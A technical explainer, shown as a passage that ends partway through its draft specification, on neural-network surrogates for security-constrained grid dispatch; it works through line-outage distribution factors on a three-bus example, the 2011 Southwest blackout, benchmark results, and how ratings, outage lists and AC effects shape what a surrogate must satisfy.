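# Neural surrogates for security-constrained grid dispatch: checking that line limits hold after an outage

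## How dispatch is secured against outages, and what a surrogate replaces

Security-constrained dispatch decides how much power each generator on an electricity grid should produce, at the lowest cost, so that no transmission line overheats even if a line or generator fails without warning. A dispatch is the set of power outputs that the grid operator assigns to the generators for one time interval, often five minutes. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines almost at once, too fast for operators to respond, so the dispatch already in force must keep the remaining lines within their limits. Finding the cheapest such dispatch means accounting for thousands of possible failures together, which can take an exact solver hours on a large grid. A surrogate is a neural network trained on the same problem to predict the solver's dispatch. It takes milliseconds, and its prediction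 is usually close but rarely exact.

### Buses, lines and limits

Engineers model a transmission grid as a graph. The nodes are buses, the points (typically in substations) where lines, generators and customers connect. The edges are lines, with transformers counted as lines. Generators inject power at some buses, and loads, such as towns and factories, draw it at others.

Every line has a thermal limit, or rating. This is the most current the line can conduct over a specified time before overheating damages it permanently, or before it sags far enough to violate public safety requirements, according to OpenEI's *Definition*, which the energy-data site takes from a glossary of reliability standards. Dispatch calculations convert that current to power, in megawatts (MW) or megavolt-amperes (MVA). The specified time matters because a line may also have a higher emergency rating that applies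 only for a limited time after a failure.

A contingency is the unplanned loss of a line or a generator. A grid is N-1 secure if all its limits still hold after the loss of any single element on an agreed list. *Dual theory of transmission line outages* (Ronellenfitsch, Manik and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the usual standard of operation. Engineers list the failures they consider credible and normally leave out rare events such as the loss of an entire substation.

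A three-bus grid illustrates most of what can go wrong. Three lines of equal reactance connect the buses in a triangle. Reactance is a line's opposition to alternating current, and routes with less of it carry more power. Bus 1 has a 350 MW generator that costs $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run. Bus 3 has a 300 MW load and a 350 MW generator that costs $50/MWh. Bus 2 has neither generator nor load. The limits are 220 MW on line 1-3 and 150 MW on each of lines 1-2 and 2-3.

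### Line flows before and after an outage

Power injected at one bus and drawn at another spreads over every route between them. The exact equations for how it spreads, the AC power flow equations, are nonlinear. Much dispatch work instead uses a linear approximation called DC power flow, which despite its name describes alternating-current grids. It holds all voltages at their nominal size, ignores losses and reactive power, and assumes that the voltage angle (the timing of the voltage wave) differs little between the two ends of a line. The flow from bus m to bus n is then

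F = (θₘ − θₙ) / x

where θ is the angle at each bus and x is the reactance of the line. The flows leaving a bus must add up to the net power injected there.

In the triangle, with x = 1 and θ₃ = 0, bus 1 injects g MW for delivery to bus 3. All power that reaches bus 2 from bus 1 continues to bus 3, so lines 1-2 and 2-3 carry the same flow, and θ₂ is θ₁/2. Line 1-3 therefore carries θ₁, and the path through bus 2 carries θ₁/2. These flows add up to g, so two thirds of the power takes the direct line and one third goes through bus 2.

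Those fractions are power transfer distribution factors (PTDFs). A PTDF is the share of an injection at a bus that flows over a given line when a fixed reference bus (the slack bus, here bus 3) absorbs the injection. *Line Outage Impact Factor (LOIF)* (2026) notes that some authors call them injection shift factors. PTDFs depend only on the grid's layout and reactances, so an operator can compute the PTDF matrix once and then turn any dispatch into all the line flows with one multiplication.

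If bus 1 supplies the whole 300 MW, line 1-3 carries 200 MW and lines 1-2 and 2-3 carry 100 MW each. All three flows are within their limits, and the cost is $6,000 an hour, the lowest of any dispatch.

Now suppose that line 1-3 fails. A line outage distribution factor, or LODF, is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to a given other line, so for a lost line l and a remaining line k:

new flow on k = old flow on k + LODFₖₗ × old flow on l

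Within the DC model this is exact. The derivation rests on a trick that *Circuit-theoretic Line Outage Distribution Factor* (2022) sets out. Leave the line in place, and imagine injecting an extra ρ MW at its sending end while drawing the same ρ MW at its receiving end. Choose ρ so that the total flow on the line comes out at exactly ρ. The line then carries only the imaginary power and exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, so the other lines carry what they would carry if it were gone. Write φₗₗ for the share of such a transfer that runs over the line itself and φₖₗ for the share that runs over line k (each is the difference of two PTDFs). The condition on ρ is

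Fₗ + φₗₗ ρ = ρ, which gives ρ = Fₗ / (1 − φₗₗ)

The flow on line k changes by φₖₗ ρ. Dividing that by Fₗ gives the formula in Ronellenfitsch and colleagues:

LODFₖₗ = φₖₗ / (1 − φₗₗ)

For the loss of line 1-3 in the triangle, φ is 2/3 for the line itself and 1/3 for line 1-2, so the LODF is (1/3)/(1/3) = 1. All 200 MW from line 1-3 moves to the path through bus 2. Lines 1-2 and 2-3 each go from 100 MW to 300 MW, twice their limit.

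The formula fails when φₗₗ equals 1. The line is then the only route between its two ends, so losing it splits the grid into two islands. N-1 security studies generally exclude such outages.

### The cheapest secure dispatch

Security-constrained optimal power flow, or SCOPF, is the problem of finding the cheapest dispatch that is secure against the listed contingencies. For line outages alone, with gᵢ for the output of generator i, cᵢ for its cost per MWh and Rₖ for the rating of line k, it reads:

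- minimise the total cost, Σ cᵢgᵢ
- subject to power balance: Σ gᵢ equals the total load
- generator limits: each gᵢ lies between that generator's minimum and maximum
- base-case line limits: |Fₖ| ≤ Rₖ for every line k, where the PTDFs give the flows from the dispatch
- post-outage line limits: |Fₖ + LODFₖₗFₗ| ≤ Rₖ for every lost line l and every remaining line k

This is the preventive form. The same outputs gᵢ appear in every constraint, so one dispatch must stay within limits after every listed contingency without re-dispatch. The corrective form allows re-dispatch after the failure, which can make the dispatch cheaper but adds a set of decision variables for each contingency. *A Fast and Scalable Iterative Solution of a Socio-Economic Security-Constrained Optimal Power* (2024) counts 85 million variables and 373 million constraints for a corrective problem with 10,000 buses and 12,706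 line and transformer outages, and calls the problem intractable to solve directly. With the full AC equations, solvers can handle only much smaller problems. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports solving corrective problems with 500 buses and 256 contingencies in under three minutes on a graphics processor.

Industry still mostly uses the DC form, according to *Combining Deep Learning and Optimization for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Velloso and Van Hentenryck, 2020). An operator can check the resulting dispatch against the AC equations and tighten the DC limits if the check fails.

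In the triangle, if line 1-3 fails, all of bus 1's output flows through bus 2, which caps that output at 150 MW. If either of the other lines fails, all of it flows over line 1-3, and the cap is 220 MW. Bus 1 has to meet the lower cap, so it makes 150 MW and the expensive generator at bus 3 makes the other 150 MW, for a total of $10,500 an hour. This is $4,500 an hour, or 75%, more than the unsecured dispatch costs, to guard against a failure that will almost certainly not happen in any given hour.

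### When a generator fails

Losing a generator removes supply but leaves the lines unchanged. The grid's frequency falls, and within seconds the remaining generators automatically raise their output, which is called primary response. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022) describes a model in which each generator has a droop slope that sets how much power it adds per unit of frequency drop, up to its maximum output.

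DC versions of the problem usually replace the frequency with one signal n, between 0 and 1, for each generator loss:

output of i after the loss = the smaller of (gᵢ + n γᵢĝᵢ) and the maximum of i

Here ĝᵢ is the generator's capacity and γᵢ is a coefficient for how strongly it responds. The signal n is the value that brings total generation back up to the load.

A security calculation has to include this response because it is bounded only by the generators' own limits, not by line flows, and Velloso and Van Hentenryck point out that it can itself overload lines. In the triangle, neither generator outage causes an overload. If the generator at bus 3 trips while making 150 MW, bus 1 rises from 150 to 300 MW (assuming a γ large enough to allow it), and the lines carry 200, 100 and 100 MW, all within limits. If the generator at bus 1 trips, bus 3 serves its own load and the lines carry nothing.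 Line outages alone therefore determine the triangle's secure dispatch, which will not be true of every grid.

"The smaller of" is the part of the formula that takes the most computation. After a given loss, each surviving generator either still responds in proportion or is stuck at its maximum, depending on the dispatch that the solver is trying to find. The solver represents these two cases with a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1. The problem needs one for every pair of a lost generator and a surviving generator, so doubling the number of generators roughly quadruples the number of binary variables. These variables turn the linear program into a mixed-integer linear program, in which the solver may have to search through combinations of zeros and ones.

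### Solving the problem exactly

Few of the post-outage limits have any effect on the cheapest secure dispatch. Velloso, Van Hentenryck and Johnson (2019), in *An Exact and Scalable Problem Decomposition for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, exploited this with a column-and-constraint generation algorithm, which starts with almost none of the limits and adds the ones it turns out to need. ("Column" refers to added variables and "constraint" to added limits.) Their version covered generator losses only. Park and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Large-Scale Preventive Security Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow*, used one that covers line losses as well. It runs like this:

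1. Solve a small master problem. This has the cost, the power balance, the generator limits and the base-case line limits, plus a requirement that the surviving generators have enough spare capacity to replace any one that fails. At first it has no post-outage line limits and no binaries.
2. Take the resulting dispatch and work out the primary response to each generator loss. No optimisation is necessary here. As n rises, no surviving generator's output ever falls, so a binary search finds the right value: try n = 0.5, go lower if generation exceeds the load and higher if it falls short, and keep halving the interval.
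3. Compute the flow on every line after every loss, using PTDFs for generator losses and LODFs for line losses, and record each overload.
4. If no overload exceeds a small tolerance (0.05 MW in the 2019 experiments), stop.
5. Otherwise add the worst-violated limits to the master problem, along with the response binaries for the generator losses involved, and return to step 1.

The final dispatch is optimal for the full problem, up to the tolerances. The master problem differs from the full problem only in that it may leave out constraints, so its optimal cost cannot be higher. Once its dispatch passes every check in step 3, that dispatch is also feasible for the full problem, so no feasible dispatch costs less. The loop must end because there are finitely many limits to add.

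On the triangle, this takes two rounds. The first master problem returns 300 MW from bus 1. The check finds 150 MW of overload on lines 1-2 and 2-3 if line 1-3 is lost, and 80 MW on line 1-3 if either other line is lost. If the algorithm adds only the two limits with the largest overloads, the second round returns 150 MW from each generator, every check passes, and the algorithm stops. It has used two of the twelve post-outage line limits in the full problem (two remaining lines for each of three line losses, and three lines for each of two generator losses).

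The algorithm by Velloso and colleagues saves much more time on larger grids. Within a four-hour limit, they could solve the fully written-out problem only for a 118-bus grid, which took 46 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for their algorithm. The algorithm took 14 seconds on a 1,888-bus grid, but 138 seconds on a smaller one with 1,354 buses and over two hours on one with 6,468, so solution time depends on more than grid size.

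Park and Van Hentenryck measured how much computation the problem takes when it includes both kinds of outage. They took six grids from a public benchmark library, varied the loads by up to 50%, and also varied the generators' costs and maximum outputs. They ran the algorithm with a commercial solver on 24 processor cores. The variable counts below are for the problem written out in full.

| Buses | Generator losses | Line losses | Continuous variables | Binary variables | Mean solve time (s) | Longest solve time (s) |
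|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 57 | 322 | 160,200 | 3,200 | 32 | 99 |
| 1,354 | 193 | 1,430 | 3.3 million | 50,000 | 97 | 1,126 |
| 1,888 | 290 | 1,567 | 4.8 million | 83,800 | 654 | 2,566 |
| 3,022 | 327 | 3,180 | 14.6 million | 106,600 | 6,932 | 15,845 |
| 4,917 | 567 | 5,066 | 38.2 million | 321,500 | 8,036 | 15,317 |
| 6,515 | 657 | 6,474 | 64.9 million | 449,400 | 9,561 | 92,430 |

The grid in the last row has 9,037 lines, and the problem has 7,132 states to consider (the intact grid, 657 generator losses and 6,474 line losses). One overload variable per line per state makes 64.5 million, nearly all of the variables in that row. These variables exist because the formulation lets a dispatch exceed a line limit with a large penalty, a choice discussed in the next section. The number of binary variables is the 657 generator losses times the grid's 684 generators.

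Solves on the largest grid took 2 hours and 39 minutes on average, ranging from 77 minutes to more than 25 hours. An operator who issues a new dispatch every five minutes would get the solution about 32 intervals late on average.

### How slow the alternative really is

Those hours are the usual reason for using a surrogate, but they depend heavily on what the problem includes. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, 2026) studied the preventive DC problem with line outages only, which has no primary response and therefore no binaries. The problem still has about 23 million constraint rows on a 2,000-bus grid. On a 500-bus grid, an exact solve with every constraint except those that provably could not matter took about 173 seconds.

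They then collected every constraint that had been binding in at least one training case, which came to six on the 500-bus grid, and solved the problem with only those six. This took about 2.2 milliseconds and gave the exact optimum on all 3,000 test cases. A neural network that chose constraints separately for each case was less than a tenth of a millisecond faster in that comparison, but its choices led to a violated limit in 4.6% of cases. Across 43 benchmark grids, the median size of the fixed set was five.

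This result depends on the emergency ratings, which were generally 1.5 times the normal ones in these experiments. When the two ratings were equal, as in the raw benchmark data, preventive security was impossible in almost every case on the grids where the ratings were varied. The fixed set also relies on a stable layout. On a 118-bus grid with a different component out of service each time, enforcing every constraint seen in earlier configurations missed one that mattered in 16.9% of new configurations, though this did not happen at 2,000 buses. An operator concerned only with line outages on a large grid whose layout seldom changes may still have little use for a surrogate, since a tiny exact solve is already fast. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi did not test the version with primary response, so the hours in the table still apply to it.

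Shortcuts exist there as well. Velloso and colleagues assumed that no generator on their 6,468-bus grid would reach its maximum output while responding, which removes the binary variables. This cut the solution time from 7,882 seconds to 481, about three minutes too long for a five-minute cycle, and the resulting dispatch cost 0.25% more.

The sources also disagree about what operators do now. *DeepOPF* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest surrogate papers, says operators solve the security-constrained problem (SCOPF) about every five minutes. Park and Van Hentenryck write that independent system operators, which run much of the American grid, do not solve it. According to them, these operators solve a simpler economic dispatch and cover generator failures with reserves, in amounts set outside the market, partly because of how much computation the SCOPF takes. If that is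 right, a surrogate in an American control room would replace a fast but cruder calculation, and the reason to use it would be better dispatch rather than speed.

### What a surrogate takes in and returns

A surrogate's inputs are the quantities that change from one interval to the next. The surrogate of Pan and colleagues takes the load at each bus and returns a number between 0 and 1 for every generator but one. It scales each number to an output between that generator's minimum and maximum, and the remaining generator supplies the rest of the load. For the 6,515-bus grid, the primal-dual surrogate of Park and Van Hentenryck takes 5,041 numbers: 3,673 loads, plus the cost and maximum output of each of 684 generators. It returns every generator's output in about 11 milliseconds on a graphics processor or 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor.

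Surrogates usually don't take the grid's layout as an input. As Chehade and Zhu (2026) observe in *Loop-OPF*, conventional surrogates absorb the layout into their weights during training, so they remain largely tied to the one network they were trained on. Taking a line out for maintenance may change every PTDF, but the surrogate still predicts dispatches for the old grid. Some newer designs accept the layout as an input.

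Replacing the exact algorithm with a plain surrogate also removes the check for overloads. The algorithm finishes only after step 3 has checked every line after every outage and found no overload above the tolerance. A plain surrogate evaluates a fixed formula and returns the result even if it would overload a line.

Suppose a surrogate for the triangle returns 156 MW for bus 1 and 144 MW for bus 3, a 4% error from the exact answer of 150 MW each. Supply equals load, and both generators are well inside their limits. The base-case flows are 104 MW on line 1-3 and 52 MW on each of the other two lines, so every line is below half its rating. An operator who checked only the intact grid would see no problem. But if line 1-3 fails, its 104 MW shifts to the path through bus 2, which already carries 52 MW. Lines 1-2 and 2-3 then each carry 156 MW, which is 6 MW over their 150 MW limit.

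The insecure dispatch is cheaper, at $10,320 an hour against $10,500 for the secure one, so a comparison on cost alone would favor it. An error of the same size in the other direction (144 MW at bus 1) would have wasted $180 an hour without making the dispatch insecure. The exact optimum lies at the limit of what is secure, as constrained optima tend to, so even a small error in a surrogate's prediction will overload a line if it is in the insecure direction.

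Larger grids have many such limits, and a predicted dispatch has to meet all of them at once. Chehade and Zhu tested whether surrogates could find a single dispatch that would keep a 300-bus grid within its limits after any of 32 line outages. Two conventional surrogates produced secure dispatches in only 1.4% and 15.7% of the test cases before any repair (a further computation that changes the dispatch to meet the constraints). Chehade and Zhu had adapted both as baselines for their own design, which was secure in every case. They counted a dispatch as insecure if it broke any limit by more than 0.001 MW. A looser tolerance would have passed more dispatches, but both baselines would probably still have done poorly, because the worst post-outage overload averaged 18.4 MW for one and 12.7 MW for the other.

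## Stating what the surrogate must satisfy

Requiring a surrogate to keep every line within its limit after any outage is incomplete without specifying which outages count, which equipment has to stay within its limits, how long an overload may last, and which equations to use for the flows. Papers on surrogates make these choices differently, so two surrogates with near-perfect feasibility scores can produce very different dispatches. A buyer has to make these choices before training starts, because a surrogate can learn only the limits that its developers put into the training problem.

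### The September 2011 blackout

A blackout in the southwestern United States shows what can happen when a requirement is incomplete. On the afternoon of September 8, 2011, a 500-kilovolt (kV) line carrying power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped. Within eleven minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico's Baja California lost power. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which writes North American reliability standards, investigated and concluded that the grid had not been in a secure N-1 state (FERC and NERC, 2012). Losing that one line should have been harmless, and no cascade had followed when it tripped two months earlier.

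Two minutes before the failure, the line was carrying 78% of its limit, and the other major paths in the area were at 38% to 89% of theirs. When the line tripped, its 1,391 MW moved to the remaining routes. Most of it went to a group of 230 kV lines that enter San Diego from the north, but about 23% went through the lower-voltage networks in between. Two transformers there, at the Coachella Valley substation, went from 83% to 130% of their normal rating, and automatic protection disconnected both within 40 seconds. More transformers, lines and generators tripped after them, until San Diego lost power.

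A different dispatch would have kept those transformers in service. FERC and NERC calculated what would have happened with 600 MW more generation in the Imperial Valley, at the San Diego end of the corridor, and 600 MW less in Arizona. The 500 kV line would have carried 20% less before it failed, and the transformers would have reached about 111% of their normal rating, below the 127% at which their protection acted.

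The utilities' studies did not predict the overload. One side of the transformers runs at 92 kV, and the utilities did not treat equipment below 100 kV as part of the bulk grid, although the 92 kV network ran parallel to the 500 kV line. Some studies also left out failures in neighbouring networks, and the line and the transformers belonged to different utilities. A surrogate trained on a model with these omissions could have met every limit in the model and still returned the dispatch that failed.

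The transformers' owner had software that found a related problem 44 minutes before the blackout. It calculated that losing one of the two transformers would push the other past its trip point. The operator was not watching the software's display, and the alarms made no sound.

### One dispatch for every outage, or a new one afterwards

In a preventive problem, one dispatch must keep the grid within its limits after each listed outage. Some surrogate papers instead use "N-1" to mean that an element has already failed and the surrogate computes a new dispatch for the remaining grid. This is useful for planned maintenance and for recovery after a failure, when FERC and NERC give operators at most 30 minutes to return to a secure state. It does not protect against the failure itself, because a new dispatch typically arrives every five minutes and the Coachella Valley transformers tripped in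 under 40 seconds.

The triangle shows how much the two meanings differ. Suppose a surrogate always returns the cheapest dispatch for the grid it receives. For the intact triangle it returns 300 MW from bus 1, and for the triangle without line 1-3 it returns 150 MW. Both dispatches respect every limit on their own grid, so the surrogate would score 100% on a test on grids with one element removed. But if line 1-3 fails while the first dispatch is in force, lines 1-2 and 2-3 still each carry twice their limit.

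The best-known surrogate of this second kind is CANOS, from Google DeepMind. Piloto, Liguori and colleagues (2024) trained it to solve the AC problem on grids of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 buses. It is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring buses along the lines and so accepts different layouts. For each grid, the team generated 300,000 examples with loads varied by up to 20%, and a second set of the same size in which half the examples were also missing one randomly chosen generator or branch (a line or transformer). An exact solver computed the best dispatch for what was left. CANOS predicts the generator outputs and bus voltages, and a fixed formula turns the voltages into line flows. Its dispatches cost within 1% of the optimum and took 33 to 65 milliseconds.

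In the raw output, at least 99.99% of branches were within their thermal ratings on every grid, with or without a missing element. But 0.00% of buses met the power balance to within the tightest tolerance that Piloto and colleagues reported, about one watt. Grid models don't need that much precision, yet even with a tolerance of 1 MW, only 47% to 74% of buses passed on the examples with missing elements, depending on the grid and the version of CANOS.

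Power balance at each bus also matters for the thermal score, because the line flows come from the predicted voltages. If the flows leaving a bus do not match what its generators and loads inject, they are the flows of a different dispatch, and finding them within limits is weak evidence that the predicted dispatch respects those limits.

Piloto and colleagues therefore also ran an AC power flow on the output. This calculation keeps the loads and almost all of the predicted generator outputs fixed, solves the AC equations for the voltages, and lets one slack generator supply whatever power is missing. Power then balances at every bus, and between 99.94% and 99.999% of branches are within their limits. But the slack generator absorbs the error, and it was within its real-power limits in only 35% to 65% of cases. On the 500-bus grid with elements missing, the better version of CANOS put that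 generator, which has a maximum output of 1,164 MW, about 15 MW outside its limits on average.

The percentage of branches within their limits also makes results on a large grid look better than they are. The 10,000-bus grid has 13,193 branches, so a score of 99.988% means an average of 1.6 overloaded branches per dispatch. That average doesn't show how large the overloads are or whether they are concentrated in a few dispatches. Chehade and Zhu used a stricter measure, the share of dispatches that met every limit.

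None of the CANOS tests checks whether a dispatch would survive the next outage. Piloto and colleagues don't claim that it would, and they list the security-constrained problem as a future application. A buyer who read only that CANOS is "robust to N-1 perturbations" could easily assume that its dispatches would survive the next outage.

### Hard limits and priced limits

The SCOPF in the previous section has hard limits: a dispatch that exceeds one is not a solution. If no dispatch can meet all of them, the solver returns nothing, which is awkward for an operator who has to issue something in the next five minutes. In practice, independent system operators use soft limits, according to Darleguy and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Hierarchical constraint reduction for the penalized security-constrained optimal power flow*. The solver may exceed a limit, but each megawatt of overload adds a penalty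 to the cost:

- minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ + M Σ ξₖₗ
- subject to |flow on line k after losing l| ≤ Rₖ + ξₖₗ, with ξₖₗ ≥ 0

Here ξₖₗ is the overload on line k after outage l, and M is the price per megawatt. The same terms apply to the intact grid. Darleguy and Lesage-Landry give the example of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States and lists a penalty of $1,500/MW both in normal operation and after a contingency.

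A high price usually gives the same dispatch as a hard limit. In the triangle, moving 1 MW of generation from bus 3 to bus 1 saves $30 an hour. Once bus 1 makes 150 MW, each further megawatt adds 1 MW of post-outage overload to each of lines 1-2 and 2-3. At MISO's price, that megawatt would cost $3,000 to save $30, so the solver stops at 150 MW. It would go further only if M were below $15.

Now suppose that maintenance limits the generator at bus 3 to 130 MW, and consider line outages alone. Bus 1 must supply the other 170 MW. The dispatch problem has no solution if the line limits are hard. If they are soft, it has a solution that overloads two lines by 20 MW each when line 1-3 fails, with a penalty of $60,000 an hour. The solver will correctly report this dispatch as feasible and optimal. With soft line limits, every dispatch that balances supply and load within the generators' limits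 is feasible.

Park and Van Hentenryck's formulation is of this kind. A surrogate trained on it can produce feasible solutions in every test case and still leave lines overloaded, so a buyer needs the size of the overloads in megawatts. Darleguy and Lesage-Landry's analysis also implies that the solver will leave an overload in place if relieving it would cost more than M per megawatt. An overload in an exact solution may therefore mean either that no secure dispatch exists or that one exists but costs too much. These are very different situations for a control room, and solving the same case again with hard limits would show which one applies.

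The penalty does have one advantage for testing, because a comparison of penalised costs would expose the insecure surrogate dispatch of 156 MW in the previous section. That dispatch looked $180 an hour cheaper than the secure one, but applying MISO's price to its two 6 MW overloads makes it $17,820 an hour more expensive.

Soft limits also make it harder to solve the exact problem using only a few constraints. Darleguy and Lesage-Landry point out that existing methods for discarding constraints assume hard limits, and that with soft limits the set of constraints that matter changes with the load. Their method predicts how many constraints each case needs and corrects the result where necessary. It cut solution time on a 39-bus grid by about 20%. This gain is modest compared with the speedups Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi found, but the grids and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

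### Which outages are on the list

A dispatch is secure only against the outages on the list it was checked against. If the list for the triangle omits the loss of line 1-3, the cheapest dispatch that passes every check has 220 MW from bus 1 and costs $8,400 an hour, $2,100 less than the properly secured one. If line 1-3 fails, lines 1-2 and 2-3 carry 220 MW each, 70 MW over their limits.

Researchers shorten the list of outages in two main ways. Chehade and Zhu dropped all outages that split their 300-bus grid, then kept only the 32 lines with the largest flows. Park and Van Hentenryck's lists were much longer, but the one for their largest grid still left out more than a quarter of the lines.

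Whether an outage causes an overload depends on how much power the lost line was carrying and how much spare capacity the other lines have. Keeping the most heavily loaded lines accounts only for the first. Each of the Coachella Valley transformers was carrying about 125 megavolt-amperes (MVA), compared with 1,391 MW on the 500 kV line. A ranking by flow would have put the transformers far down the list, yet losing one pushed the other past its trip point.

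The LODF formula fails for outages that split the grid. Piloto and colleagues also avoided these outages, by drawing a different element whenever a removal would have disconnected the grid. No dispatch can prevent the harm from some of them. For example, a town with a single line and no generator of its own will lose power when that line fails. But if the single line connects a power station, losing it affects the rest of the grid as a generator outage would. The other generators respond, the flows shift, and a line somewhere else may overload. An outage list that includes generator losses covers most of these cases, but Chehade and Zhu's does not because it has only line outages.

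A single contingency can remove more than one element. A fault on a line can cause the protection to disconnect a transformer or a second line too. FERC's rule, which the blackout inquiry quotes, is that a simulated contingency must be one that "faithfully duplicates what will happen in the actual system", including everything that disconnects together. A contingency list made by deleting one line at a time from a benchmark file will miss these events.

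A specification needs a list of the equipment to monitor for overloads after each outage, as well as a list of outages. Before the 2011 blackout, adding the 500 kV line to the list of outages would not have been enough if the model had still left out the 92 kV network. Both lists also have to extend some way into the neighbouring grids.

### Which rating, and for how long

Emergency ratings vary by equipment, both in how far they exceed the normal rating and in how long they apply. The line that failed in 2011 had a flow limit of 1,800 MW and a 30-minute emergency rating of 2,431 MW, which is 35% higher. The emergency rating of the Coachella Valley transformers was only 10% above normal. A single multiplier for the whole grid, such as the 1.5 that Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi generally used, would have been far too high for those transformers. The CANOS data include long-term, short-term and emergency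 ratings for every branch, but Piloto and colleagues enforced only the long-term one.

The choice of rating can decide whether a dispatch passes. Suppose lines 1-2 and 2-3 of the triangle had emergency ratings of 180 MW for 15 minutes. Bus 1 could then make 180 MW, and the cost would fall from $10,500 to $9,600 an hour. The surrogate's 156 MW, which is insecure under the normal rating, would be comfortably secure. But after a failure of line 1-3, the operator would have 15 minutes to bring the flow back to 150 MW. If the flow started at 180 MW, the generator at bus 3 would need to increase its output by 30 MW, or 2 MW per minute. If it can't, the 180 MW dispatch is not secure, even though it meets the emergency rating. The specification should therefore state how many minutes the emergency rating allows and how fast the generators can change their output.

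Protection settings are another limit to check. In 2011 the transformers' relays tripped at 127% of the normal rating, only 17 percentage points above the emergency rating of 110%, which left operators almost no time to react. With the alternative dispatch that FERC and NERC calculated, the transformers would have stayed in service at about 111%. That dispatch would have met a requirement to avoid trips but narrowly failed one to respect emergency ratings.

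Ratings also vary with the weather, because a line sheds heat faster in cold air. Grid operators traditionally used fixed ratings based on conservative temperature assumptions. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), the text of Order 881, requires transmission providers to adjust ratings for air temperature. According to Southwest Power Pool's *FERC Order 881*, grid operators must also accept hourly rating updates, and transmission providers must use "uniquely determined" emergency ratings, meaning ones worked out separately from the normal ratings.

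Compliance is well behind the original deadline of July 2025. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, was the first grid operator to adopt the adjusted ratings fully, on March 4, 2026, as Utility Dive reported. The other operators' plans at that point were:

| Grid operator | Planned start or deadline |
|---|---|
| Southwest Power Pool | September 1, 2026 |
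| ISO New England | December 15, 2026 |
| California ISO | December 17, 2026 |
| MISO | End of 2028 |
| New York ISO | December 31, 2028 |

MISO's independent market monitor estimated that the lack of temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings cost transmission customers half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024, according to a FERC commissioner's statement on MISO's extension.

PJM's line ratings now change every hour with temperature forecasts for 47 regions, according to T&D World's *PJM Implements Ambient-Air Adjusted Transmission Line Ratings Under FERC Order 881*, so a surrogate must take ratings as an input instead of treating them as constants. A surrogate that learned fixed ratings would produce insecure dispatches in hot hours and needlessly expensive ones in cool hours. If heat lowers the limits on lines 1-2 and 2-3 of the triangle from 150 to 140 MW, the old answer of 150 MW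 leaves a 10 MW overload after the loss of line 1-3. If cold air raises the limits to 170 MW, the old answer wastes $600 an hour.

Giving the neural network the ratings is not enough either. CANOS receives each branch's rating as an input, but the ratings did not vary in its training data, so it could not learn how the best dispatch changes when a rating does. Piloto and colleagues suggest varying the ratings in future work.

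The thousands of ratings in force for the interval are safer inputs than 47 temperatures, because temperature alone may not determine every rating. *FERC-881* (Le, 2026) reports that PJM looks up most ratings from tables by temperature, but that some equipment is exempt from the temperature adjustment, some has conditional ratings, and some has dynamic ratings with their own forecasts. PJM also records the duration of emergency ratings separately for each piece of equipment.

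### DC flows and AC flows

Most of the security-constrained surrogates so far use the DC model, which follows real power only. What heats a line is current, and current depends on two things that the DC model leaves out. One is reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. It delivers no energy but still takes up room on the line. The other is voltage, since a line needs more current to carry the same power at a lower voltage. With P for real and Q for reactive power, the apparent power on a line is

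S = √(P² + Q²)

and the current is proportional to S divided by the voltage.

The triangle's secure dispatch, with 150 MW from each generator, passes every DC check but can still overload a line after an outage. If line 1-3 fails, line 1-2 carries 150 MW in the DC model, exactly its limit. If line 1-2 also carries 50 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of reactive power, its apparent power is √(150² + 50²), or about 158 MVA, which is 8 MVA over the limit. If the voltage has also dropped by 5%, the line carries as much current as it would at 166 MVA and normal voltage.

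An outage tends to make both effects worse, because the remaining lines carry more current, consume more reactive power and pull the voltage down. In 2011, the voltage at two substations in western Arizona and southeastern California fell by 6.9% and 6.7% just after the 500 kV line tripped. When the voltage is 6.9% lower, a line needs about 7% more current to carry the same power. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) lists what PTDFs and LODFs cannot capture accurately: voltage violations, reactive power shifts, losses, and apparent-power limit violations.

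Piloto and colleagues took some measurements of the gap but did not test further outages. As a baseline for CANOS, they solved the DC problem exactly and then ran an AC power flow on the resulting dispatch. The DC solutions respected every line limit in the DC model. In the AC results for the full grids, 0.15% of branches were overloaded at 500 buses, 0.19% at 2,000 and 0.015% at 10,000, or about one, seven and two branches per dispatch on average. The slack generator was outside its limits in every case, by an average of 403 MW on the 500-bus grid.

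These figures probably overstate the problem for a real control room. A plain DC model ignores losses, so one generator had to make up all of them afterwards, and the lines around it carried the extra power. A DC model that estimates losses in advance and spreads them over many generators should do better. Still, a surrogate that reproduced the plain DC solution perfectly would inherit these overloads, and comparing it with DC labels would not reveal them.

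A buyer can require the limits to hold in the AC equations, or accept a DC surrogate and require a margin. In the triangle, lowering the DC limits on lines 1-2 and 2-3 to 140 MW would leave room for the 50 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, since √(140² + 50²) is just under 149. This margin costs $300 an hour and would not also cover the voltage drop. Setting the margin for a DC surrogate still requires AC studies of the particular grid.

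### A specification to write down

The following wording fixes each of these choices. The numbers are examples, and an operator would replace them with its own.

1. **Dispatch.** For each five-minute interval, the surrogate returns one dispatch. That dispatch must meet items 2 to 5 before any outage and after every listed contingency, with automatic generator response but no re-dispatch.
2. **Flows.** An AC power flow determines compliance. Supply must match load plus losses, and every generator, including the slack generator, must stay within its limits.
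3. **Ratings.** Before an outage, all monitored equipment stays within its normal rating for that hour. After an outage, it stays within its emergency rating and below the setting at which its protection trips. The generators must be able to bring it back to its normal rating before the emergency rating expires.
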